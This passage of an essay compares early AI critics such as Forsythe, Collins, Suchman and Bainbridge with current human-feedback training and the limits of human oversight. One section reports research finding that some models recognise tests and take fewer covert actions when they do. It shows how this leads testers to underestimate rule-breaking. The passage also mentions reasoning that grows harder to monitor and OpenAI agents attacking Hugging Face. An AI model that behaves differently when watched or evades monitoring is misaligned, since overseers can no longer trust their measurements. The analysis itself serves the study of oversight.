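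These roles call for different checks. Developers often measure how much raters agree, which is useful if there is a correct answer or if raters are supposed to imitate the designers, but is a poor test when raters represent a divided population. A developer who removes raters for giving too many unexpected answers could remove most of a minority before calculating any scores. Coyne recommends separating the questions that raters answer and choosing a suitable role for each, instead of using one procedure for all of them.

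The engineers Forsythe studied treated what their expert said as evidence about the facts. They usually asked only one expert, so they rarely had to decide how to handle disagreement between experts.

### Who gets asked, and where

The old and new methods resemble each other most in how much developers decide before anyone answers a question.

| | Expert systems that Forsythe studied | Human feedback training |
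|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Usually one specialist | Usually many paid raters |
| Setting | An interview away from the job | Isolated examples on a screen |
| What they provide | Explanations, which engineers turn into rules | Choices between outputs |
| What is easily lost | Social and routine work, other experts' views | The situation of use, reasons for a choice, who disagreed |

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) criticises having raters judge examples "in the lab", without the context in which somebody would use the output. Many harms come from how people and institutions use a system. A rater can tell that a reply is polite without knowing that a thousand landlords will send it to tenants who have no heating.

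They also point out that some developers have told raters little about what to look for. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think this leads to inconsistent standards and avoids responsibility for deciding what is acceptable, though one could defend it as a way to avoid imposing the researchers' values. Under Coyne's distinction, leaving the interpretation to raters makes more sense if they represent a community than if they are supposed to apply the designers' policy.

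They also complain that asking which response is less harmful accepts some harm from the start, since both responses may be bad. The formula makes this problem worse because it depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 100.405 and 100. Comparing two bad responses can show which is better, but not whether either is good enough. A developer who thinks of this can include a refusal among the options or ask for a separate rating of acceptability.

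Developers sometimes replace the human raters with another language model. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much. Nobody who might object to a particular answer then sees it during training, unless the developers check some of the model's judgements themselves.

When machine learning researchers do consult specialists, they often have a narrow idea of what specialists can offer. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on developing machine learning systems. Many of the papers never defined expertise, and few of the researchers looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification. They tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, often by having them label data. Díaz and Smith connect this to Forsythe's account of engineers who treated knowledge as a thing to extract. Díaz and Smith searched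 only paper titles, so they could easily have missed projects that involved experts more fully but didn't mention it in the title.

### Specialists and a teaching chatbot

Fieldwork like Forsythe's is still possible. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was building a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, attending its daily meetings, reading its messages and recording 70.8 hours of observations. The team's three members worked with experienced teaching consultants at the same university.

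The team wanted the consultants to supply model conversations for training the chatbot. It had trouble getting enough conversations, so it found workarounds and then used data augmentation, which produces additional training examples from existing material. The consultants got tired of repetitive tasks, and some worried about having their knowledge built into training data. What the chatbot learned from them therefore depended on how many examples they had the patience to write, as well as on their knowledge of teaching.

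Forsythe would probably have recognised this, but also noticed some improvements. The team consulted several specialists and developed the criteria for judging the chatbot with them. This gave the specialists some say in what counted as a good answer, which they would not have had if they had only supplied examples. They found the task hard, partly because they knew little about AI. The team combined the specialists' assessments with those of the developers and of another language model.

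The study covers one small university project, and the team's use of model conversations and criteria differs from asking raters to compare outputs. It can't show how a large AI company treats its raters, but it does show that having willing specialists nearby isn't enough to get their judgement into a system, even when the people building it take that problem seriously.

### Judgements without explanations

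An important difference between the two methods is that Forsythe's engineers could use only what a specialist managed to explain, or what they could infer from the explanation, whereas a rater doesn't have to explain anything. Someone who has just read two condolence letters can often say at once which is kinder, even if she would struggle to write down a rule for kindness.

The reward model can learn from thousands of such choices without anyone stating the rule. Coyne quotes the view that human feedback is especially useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Learning from choices avoids much of the difficulty that Collins described as tacit knowledge. It can also require little human effort. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report that early experiments with games and simulated robots needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's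 interactions with its environment.

A reward model can learn a pattern that neither the raters nor the developers have noticed, whereas an expert system's builders had to notice that something was missing before they could write a rule for it. This is a large advantage over rule-writing, and critics of human feedback sometimes underestimate it.

But a rater can express a preference only about something she sees that differs between the outputs. If both letters reveal a family secret, her choice doesn't train the reward model to penalize revealing it. If one letter contains a false claim that she can't check, she may choose it for its better style. This method could also miss the physician's phone call. She might prefer an answer that suggests questioning an odd laboratory result, but only if the developers thought to include such a result and one of the outputs made that suggestion.

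The reward model may also learn the wrong pattern from good choices. If the kinder letters happen to be longer, the model may score longer letters higher even when the extra sentences are useless. Developers can't read this pattern in the reward model the way they could read a rule in MYCIN, so they have to find it by testing.

### The extent of Forsythe's foresight

Forsythe identified an important part of the cause when she traced what was missing from a system to how its builders collected knowledge and to assumptions they didn't realise they were making. Developers who use human feedback still decide whom to ask, what to show them and how to treat disagreement, and Coyne finds that they often leave these choices unexplained. Forsythe's explanation doesn't fully apply to human feedback, because she put much of the blame on the gap between what specialists do and what they can say, and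 raters' choices can convey some of what they can't say. Her explanation also doesn't cover what happens when training pushes a model toward a score that leaves something out.

She described the failure itself less well. A system that falls off the knowledge cliff gives bad advice because its builders didn't prepare it for the case. A model trained on feedback may have the knowledge a case requires and still serve the preferences of the wrong people, or produce whatever raters tend to like. Her question about the migraine system comes closer to this second kind of failure, because it concerns whose expectations the builders had put into the system. She saw that a technical product could carry its builders' values without anyone having decided that it should, which is part of the alignment problem.

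Forsythe's work gives little guidance about more capable systems. When a system falls off the cliff, the failure is sudden and fairly easy to notice, and it should happen less often as the system learns to handle more cases. In the example of the teenager, by contrast, training harder on the same votes raises the chance of the majority's answer from 60 to 98 per cent, and the model's average score rises throughout. Roy reads Forsythe as having little hope that AI researchers could build knowledge-based systems at all. Forsythe was mostly explaining why the systems of her time disappointed people, and did not ask what would happen if a much better system had the same omissions.

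## Users who correct the machine and shallow human oversight

Machines go into use with gaps, whether engineers write their rules or raters train them, and users fill many of those gaps. Collins and others argued that people do this without noticing, and then credit the machine with their own work. Alignment researchers rely on the same people to oversee the machine and catch its errors, but people who correct errors without noticing them are unlikely to report them.

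### The calculator and the psychiatrist

When someone mutters, the listener usually works out the words from the context and carries on. This is called repair, and Collins (2021) argues in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* that people do it for machines too. He repeats an example from his 1990 book, in which he wants to know his height in centimetres. He is 69 inches tall, so he keys in 69 × 2.54, and the calculator displays 175.26. His height matches that figure for a fraction of a second at most, because breathing and the state of his hair change it. He takes the answer as 175 without thinking.

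The rounding takes some judgement. If Collins measured himself to the nearest inch, he is between 68.5 and 69.5 inches tall, or between 173.99 and 176.53 centimetres, so even the 5 in 175 is doubtful. An engineer converting the length of a machine part might need the .26, but the calculator shows both of them the same digits. Collins considers knowing how far to round part of being good at arithmetic, and says people overestimate calculators' ability at it because people keep repairing the calculators' mistakes.

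"Mistakes" is a stretch, since the calculator multiplies correctly, but the user does part of the job, doesn't count it, and gives the calculator credit for all of it. Collins (1990) generalized this in *Artificial experts*, arguing that machines get some of their abilities from the way people embed them in society. A trial in which people quietly tidy up a machine's output therefore measures the machine and the people together. If the trial goes well and the owners then let the machine work alone, they are relying on a result that depended partly on people's help.

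Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had shown in the 1960s how much meaning people will supply when they converse with a machine by typing. Suchman explains that his ELIZA program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and transformed the sentence using a rule attached to that word. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark with no particular content or reused something from earlier. According to anecdotes, some people typed to ELIZA for a while believing they were talking to a colleague.

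One version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, which was a shrewd choice. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose rather than that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption. Suchman adds that people generally take an unexplained remark to need no explanation, so a program that says little seems to understand a lot. She writes that once a computer shows some recognisably human ability, people are inclined to assume it has the rest.

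Weizenbaum also saw that ELIZA depended on concealing its failures to understand. A program that could hold a real conversation would have to reveal those failures so that the other person could correct them.

Collins thought the danger depended on who was correcting the machine. Ennals, who reviewed *Artificial Experts* in 1991, quotes him as saying that knowledge nobody can fully explain causes insoluble problems only if non-experts are expected to use the system. An expert can fill the gaps and may notice a bad answer, while a novice may do neither. Ennals remarks that this conclusion would pose problems for companies trying to sell expert systems.

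More than thirty years later, Collins (2024) reports in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that he asked ChatGPT who he was, and the answer listed six books he had supposedly written. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one apparently didn't exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. Collins spotted the errors because he knows what he has written, but he thought the format and style would give an innocent reader no reason to question the list. Few people know his work well enough to correct it, whereas most adults can ignore the .26 because they know enough about height.

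His older argument needs some revision. In 2021 he described predictive text and spell-checkers as clunky attempts at repair, and said that machines could not make sense of damaged or context-dependent speech the way people do. Current language models routinely handle misspelt and half-finished requests. Users therefore have less to repair in an ordinary exchange, and the remaining errors are more likely to be ones they can't see.

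### Bainbridge in the control room

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the automatic control of industrial plants, not AI, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers often think of the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but still leave him the tasks they can't think how to automate. Usually he has to watch the system and take over if it goes wrong.

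Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may be inexperienced when he has to take over. An experienced operator makes few adjustments when changing a setting, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. The operator will also probably have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than average.

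The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in during an emergency has no time for this. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later generations would not have those skills.

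Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't monitor for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. At one plant that Bainbridge knew of, night-shift operators went back to controlling the process by hand unless managers stayed on site.

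Bainbridge's most serious irony is that even a skilled and attentive operator has what she called an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator can't follow it as it works and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should tell which ones to accept.

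Bainbridge expected better technology to make people's contribution more crucial. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed later case studies and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It relied on published or reported cases, so it couldn't determine how common the ironies were.

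### How checking becomes shallow

Oversight can become shallow even when everyone tries to do it properly. Overseers may fill gaps in the machine's output without noticing, lose the skill to judge what they see, or receive more than they can read, and the evidence differs for each of these problems.

An experiment on programmers comes close to testing whether people notice their own repairs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the impact of early-2025 AI on experienced open-source developer productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

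They had spent time prompting the tools, waiting for them, and checking and reworking the code. They must have known this, but they seem to have left it out when judging how much the AI had helped, much as Collins left out the rounding. Another possible explanation is that the work felt quicker because it was less tiring. The experiment was small, and the tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may well have gone. But developers' impressions are still weak evidence of how much an AI system contributes.

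Some of the best recent evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

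This fits Bainbridge's prediction, and it happened within months to experienced doctors. However, the study didn't assign the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors found adenomas themselves, not how well they caught the AI system's errors, though a doctor who is worse at seeing adenomas will presumably miss more of those that the system misses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's general point that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for.

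The volume of AI output can overwhelm human reviewers even when they have kept their skills. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges them.

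The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and his colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, relative to other developers whose use didn't change in the same months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI doesn't necessarily account for the whole increase. The main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level.

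The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The table applies the human review shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests, to give approximate results.

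| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many had no human review at all. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But the typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had no more time to give.

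Excessive trust in AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review than similar changes by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. Reviewers apparently took AI-written code seriously when they reviewed it.

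Despite the thinner review, the merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat both as roughly flat and as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the extra code had been obviously broken, developers would probably have rejected or undone much more of it.

The merge rate is a poor measure of code quality, however, because the review that decides what to merge had become more lenient or automated. The revert rate is more informative, but it includes only changes whose problems someone noticed. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and colleagues catch half of them after merging, giving 20 reverts. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 80 and colleagues catch only a quarter, there are still 20 reverts. The revert rate stays at 2 per cent while undetected faults rise from 20 to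 60. Neither measure would reveal code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers a partial comparison from open-source projects, using AI research and development code from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use received a human review throughout the period. The review rate for those with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

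Bainbridge only partly anticipated the volume problem, because her operators lost concentration from having too little to do, whereas the reviewers had too much. Her remark about speed fits the reviewers' situation better. She wrote that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. The company in the study set a target that encouraged the opposite.

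### Machines that explain themselves

An overseer who can't check every result might instead look at how the machine reached its results. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a person or another program can search those steps for signs of trouble. METR used this kind of text to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face.

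Suchman had doubts about an earlier version of this idea. Designers in the 1980s wanted "self-explanatory" machines, and she found that they used the term in two ways. A tool can be self-explanatory if people can see what its designer meant it for. A computer might also explain itself more as a person does, by understanding what the user is doing and giving reasons for its own behaviour. She thought the field moved between these meanings without settling on one.

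She saw why people might accept the second meaning too easily. A computer's inner workings are complicated and mostly hidden, so assuming it has sensible reasons is easier than finding out how it works. Explanations in terms of purposes "relieve us of the burden of actually understanding the mechanism", she wrote. She also drew on Garfinkel's observation that people treat what they see as evidence of an underlying pattern, then use the pattern to interpret what they see. An overseer who already believes a model is working carefully may read its steps as careful.

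Written reasoning is better evidence of how a program works than ELIZA's remarks, because the model uses its earlier steps as it produces later ones. It is worse evidence than MYCIN's reply to WHY, which displayed the rule the program was applying, because a model's text may omit things that influenced its answer. The text can still be useful. If an agent writes that it has found a file of expected answers, an overseer has good reason to check what it did with the file.

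How useful a model's reasoning is for oversight can change from one model to the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Suchman's analysis suggests why a reader might overestimate an explanation, but gives no particular reason to expect a newer machine's explanations to be less informative.

### When the machine behaves differently under observation

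All of these accounts assume that a machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported evidence that some models don't. The models sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested, and recognising this made them less likely to take covert actions such as withholding relevant information from the user.

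Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but in only 0.5 per cent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves normally in the rest, the testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 per cent, less than a third of the rate in ordinary tasks. Running more tests would only make them more confident of the wrong number. If the next model recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.7 per cent, and the developer may report an improvement even though the new model behaves no better in ordinary tasks.

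None of the critics described a machine that behaves differently when someone is checking it. Bainbridge's controllers could hide a fault by compensating for it, and Weizenbaum designed ELIZA to conceal its lack of understanding, but both would have behaved the same whether or not anyone was checking. A skilled, rested overseer with plenty of time would largely solve the problems that Collins and Bainbridge described. But even that overseer could study a model's test results carefully and still be wrong about how it behaves outside the tests.

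The critics described the human side of shallow oversight well. Collins and Weizenbaum explained that people overrate a machine when they contribute to its performance and don't count their own repairs. Bainbridge explained that people lose the ability to check a machine because unused skills fade and because they can't follow decisions that a computer makes faster and on more information. These explanations hold up, but they don't explain why a system would behave better in a test.

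Bainbridge also described what happens as systems become more capable, which the other critics mostly did not. Failures become rarer, operators get less practice, and the decisions become harder for a person to judge. She came from human factors research, not the group around Suchman and Dreyfus, so the credit belongs to a neighbouring field. Collins's account of repair suggests the opposite trend, since a machine that understood social context would need less help from its users. Even Bainbridge mainly asked whether an operator could tell that a computer was "following its rules correctly". An operator could do that and still not notice that the system's rules, or its reward, were wrong from the start.

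## The reply that the critics denied dangerous capabilities

Most of the critics expected AI to stay fairly bad at most things. Their opponents can argue that the critics therefore could not have foreseen the danger that alignment researchers worry about, whatever they noticed about incomplete instructions or trusting users. In the opponents' view, a misaligned system is dangerous only if it can act competently in many kinds of situation, and the critics held that nobody could build such a system, or not for a very long time.

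People can work out the consequences of things they don't expect to happen, so "could not" is too strong. An engineer who is sure that a dam will never be funded can still say which villages it would flood, though he probably won't spend long on the question. The more plausible version of the reply is that the critics' doubts gave them little reason to ask what a competent machine would do with a bad objective.

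The claim about danger should also be limited to machines that acquire new powers for themselves, since the critics hardly discussed those. Smith, however, mentions an American early-warning system in which a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles and caused a false alarm. The chip wasn't competent at anything, but it could still have helped to start a war because of what people had connected it to. A more competent system might also gain access to things that nobody had given it.

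### What each critic denied

Someone who says AI can't do something may mean that no machine ever could, that no program made of written rules could, or that AI won't be able to do it for a long time.

Dreyfus's argument was mainly about programs that follow explicit rules, though people often remember him as saying that machines can't think, partly because he called his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought people see what matters in a situation straight away because they have bodies, needs and long practice at getting around in the world. A program has only facts, so it needs a rule for picking out the relevant ones, then another rule for when to apply that rule, and so on without end.

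This doesn't apply directly to a machine that learns from examples. When neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, became popular again in the 1980s, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart took them more seriously than rule-based AI, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), they retold what they called a legend about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network sorted the photographs correctly, including some held back from training, but then failed on a new set. Somebody eventually noticed that the photographs with tanks and those without came from days with different weather, and that the network had learned to tell sunshine from cloud.

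The events may never have happened, but the story describes a system that does well on a test for a reason its designers didn't intend. That puts Dreyfus closer to current concerns than his reputation suggests. But the brothers concluded from it that networks lack human common sense, and did not warn that a more capable network with the same fault might be more dangerous.

Collins made his firmest prediction in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). He argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language, or pass a demanding Turing test, until it took a full part in human society. He added that gradual improvements to existing techniques would not enable a computer to take part in this way, but he left open the possibility that some quite different machine might one day do so.

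Suchman described an "intractable problem" only for projects that depend on settling in advance what instructions will mean in every situation. A machine that worked out what instructions meant as it went along would not face that problem in the same form. Suchman (1995) complained that readers often reduced her position to the claim that all generalisation is impossible, which she pointed out is self-refuting.

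Smith's remark that AI was as far from human levels of reliability and responsibility "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon" sounds the most dismissive. Just before it, he said he wouldn't argue that responsible machines are inherently impossible. His comparison is also about responsibility, not power. He was writing about proposed systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles, and he cited a 1984 report in which a Defense Department advisory board said the military needed computers a billion times more powerful than the research systems of the time. Smith worried that people would give enormous power to a machine with no judgement.

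| Critic | What the critic doubted | Strength of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Common sense made of explicit rules | Impossible in that form; unlikely for networks without human bodies and needs |
| Collins | Fluent language without a part in human society | Impossible through gradual improvement of the techniques of 2018 |
| Suchman | Settling the meaning of instructions in advance | Impossible for any system that depends on it |
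| Smith | Responsible judgement | Possible in principle but extremely far off |

None of these doubts rules out every possible machine, so we can't say the critics believed they had proved there was nothing to fear. The reply doesn't really depend on that claim, since someone who merely thinks capable machines are remote also has little reason to worry about them. But it fits Smith badly, since he thought the danger was close because the machines would be stupid.

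### A penguin without a plan

Philip Agre and David Chapman were AI researchers who wanted a better way to build machines that act, though they too can look like deniers because they attacked the idea that intelligent action comes from carrying out plans. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program that played a video game by improvising.

The game was Pengo, which Spector describes in *Situated Activity*. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. A bee that gets close enough kills the penguin. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks, which slide across the maze and can crush whatever they hit.

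A conventional planning program would look ahead for a good sequence of moves. Suppose the penguin can step in four directions or kick, so it has five options at each step. To look ten steps ahead, the program would have to consider 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences. The bees move partly at random, so they might spoil the chosen sequence after its first step.

Pengi decides afresh at each moment what to do. It picks things out by the part they are playing, such as the bee that is chasing the penguin or the block that the penguin could kick at that bee. It doesn't maintain a complete model of the maze, with a name and position for every bee and block. If another bee takes up the chase, the same rule applies to it, so the program never has to work out which bee is which. In their summary, Agre and Chapman call the resulting activity "apparently planful", although the program contains no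 plan.

Agre later decided that Pengi was less of a break with the past than he had hoped. It saw the maze from above, as a human player does, and had no body in the maze to make nearby things matter more than distant ones. Anything on the screen might be relevant, so the program constantly had to shift its attention. It could keep track of a particular object only by following it across the screen. Agre gave up the idea that one could throw out the foundations of AI and start again, though he didn't call the program a failure.

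Agre also noticed that the paper had become popular partly because the American military was then becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots. This counts against the claim that he denied dangerous capabilities. Military planners could use his ideas because the ideas were about making machines act more competently in places nobody could map in advance.

Chapman wrote in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that plans are not necessary for activity, or necessarily useful to it. If he was right, capable machines might arrive sooner than researchers who relied on planning expected, since builders could skip some of the hardest work. The machines would also be harder to supervise in one respect, because a program like Pengi has no plan for a person to approve before it acts.

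### Vera and Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, who had helped found AI in the 1950s, had good reason to take the attack on planning personally. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that the critics had misdescribed AI programs and declared them incapable of things that some could already do. These programs worked by manipulating symbols, which are patterns that stand for something and give the system access to that thing or to stored information about it. A symbol need not be a word, and nobody has to be conscious of it.

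One example that Vera and Simon criticized was Suchman's canoeist, who may plan a course through rapids but, once in the water, effectively drops the plan and relies on skill. They thought experienced canoeists would find this very odd. They argued that anyone who couldn't more or less follow the planned route would be foolish to try the rapids, and that stunt performers often say 99 per cent of the work is planning. In their view, a plan can be a strategy for choosing each action from the latest information, including what to do when the canoe drifts off course, rather than a fixed list of movements.

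They backed this up with working programs. Navlab, a robot vehicle, had driven itself for half a mile through a suburb at 8 to 10 miles an hour, and had later gone faster than 40 on a public highway. In one version, a neural network learned to steer by matching camera images to a human driver's actions. The network could follow a road but could not determine which way to turn to reach a destination, so another part of the program took over at those points, using a map.

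They also discussed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by storing a list of goals and working through them without looking at the pegs, so it fails if somebody moves a disk in the meantime. Another solves it without storing a list, although the puzzle seems to require planning. It looks for the largest disk that isn't yet on the final peg. If something is in the way, it looks for the largest obstacle and tries to move that to the spare peg, and it repeats this until it finds a disk it can move. After moving that disk, it looks at the pegs again to choose the next move.

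With three disks on peg A and peg C as the destination, the second program starts with the goal of moving the large disk to C. The middle disk is in the way, so the next goal is to move that to B. The small disk blocks that move, so the program moves the small disk to C. It solves the puzzle in seven moves. Although it is an ordinary symbolic program, it can carry on after any interruption because the positions of the disks give it all the information it needs.

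This is a good answer to the claim that such programs can't improvise, but a weaker one to the photocopier study. The copier's help program worked in much the same way, and it failed because it couldn't detect what the user thought she was doing. The puzzle can't test whether a program would notice a misunderstanding, because every relevant fact can be read from the pegs.

Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. She had never told AI researchers to give up plans, and she denied only that plans control what people do. On this view, studying the river helps a canoeist start from a good position, and the canoeist relies on skill from there. Vera and Simon knew that she had said something like this on the same page as the canoe example, but they thought it contradicted her stronger statements.

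Much of the disagreement is over the word "plan". If a plan can be any strategy for responding to what happens, then the canoeist follows one throughout, and so does Pengi. Agre complained that AI researchers could stretch the word to fit any orderly behaviour, which made it almost impossible to offer them an alternative. The dispute was about how people and machines manage to act at all, so a machine that competently pursued the wrong goal would not have supported either side.

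### Collins and the goats

Collins has continued to test his ideas on language models, and his position has changed. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe the models as "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies", meaning that they appear to have human intelligence and even socialisation, perhaps without any understanding. Collins and Thorne think AI can now handle fluent speech, or nearly. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 prediction, because no language model participates fully in human society. They reply in effect that neural networks come much closer to participating than earlier programs did, and they call the success of language models partly a triumph for the sociology of knowledge. This reply preserves the theory but makes it much less useful for predicting what a machine can't do.

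They now argue that models seem to get cleverer largely because people write down the answers to more questions, and the models learn from what people have written. Developers also correct some answers by hand. On this view, a model should fail on any kind of question that nobody has discussed yet.

To test this, Collins and Thorne changed the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle in which a game show has a car in one box and goats in two others. A contestant picks box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because box A has the car only one time in three. In their version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A survivor may well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. The probabilities are the same, but now the contestant should stay with box A, which has a goat two times in three.

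In late April 2025 Collins and Thorne put this to 20 models and got the advice to switch from all of them. One response included the claim that the mathematics stays the same even in a world with limited resources. Collins and Thorne also received 14 replies from people and kept ten. All ten people considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, although some got the probabilities wrong. One person chose box C, where the goat was already visible, which is the best answer if the rules allow it.

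The difference is too large to be luck. Even if all four rejected replies are counted as misses, 10 of 14 people saw the point and none of the 20 models did. If people and models were equally likely to see it, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. But this calculation treats the models as independent, and six of them were versions of ChatGPT. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because Collins and Thorne had explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking about the apocalypse, which was a strong hint that the apocalypse mattered. They don't report giving the models the same introduction.

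Collins and Thorne's account of why models improve has a more serious problem, which they partly acknowledge. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. It later got this right, presumably because people had discussed the glass doors online or a developer had stepped in. Collins then invented a version with solid doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. Probably not many people had written about this version, and Collins and Thorne say that how ChatGPT managed it "remains a puzzle".

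They also expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once people have read and discussed it. This concession is honest, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because they could count a failure as confirmation and attribute a success to publication. A better test would use new, private problems each time and record whether models fail less often on their first attempt.

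ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes fairly close. It consists of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover, and the foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for verified scores. People can solve all the games. When the test was released, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9 per cent with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Collins and Thorne could still object, since developers knew what sort of game to expect and could have trained on similar ones. But nobody had published solutions to these games, and the models solved many of them. Collins and Thorne's statement that models fail "as soon as new kinds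 of questions are asked" no longer looks right, at least as a general rule.

The evidence from mathematics is more ambiguous. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from Epoch AI, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. This is hard to reconcile with Collins and Thorne's view that models match doctoral students only at searching the literature. But they also expect machines to do well in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress means solving predefined puzzles. Much of mathematics may fit that description.

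METR's figures matter most for the old denials because they concern long stretches of work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and METR's later updates put the 50 per cent time horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable above 16 hours, so the second figure is a rough lower limit. Even so, the increase counts strongly against the critics' doubts that AI could act competently.

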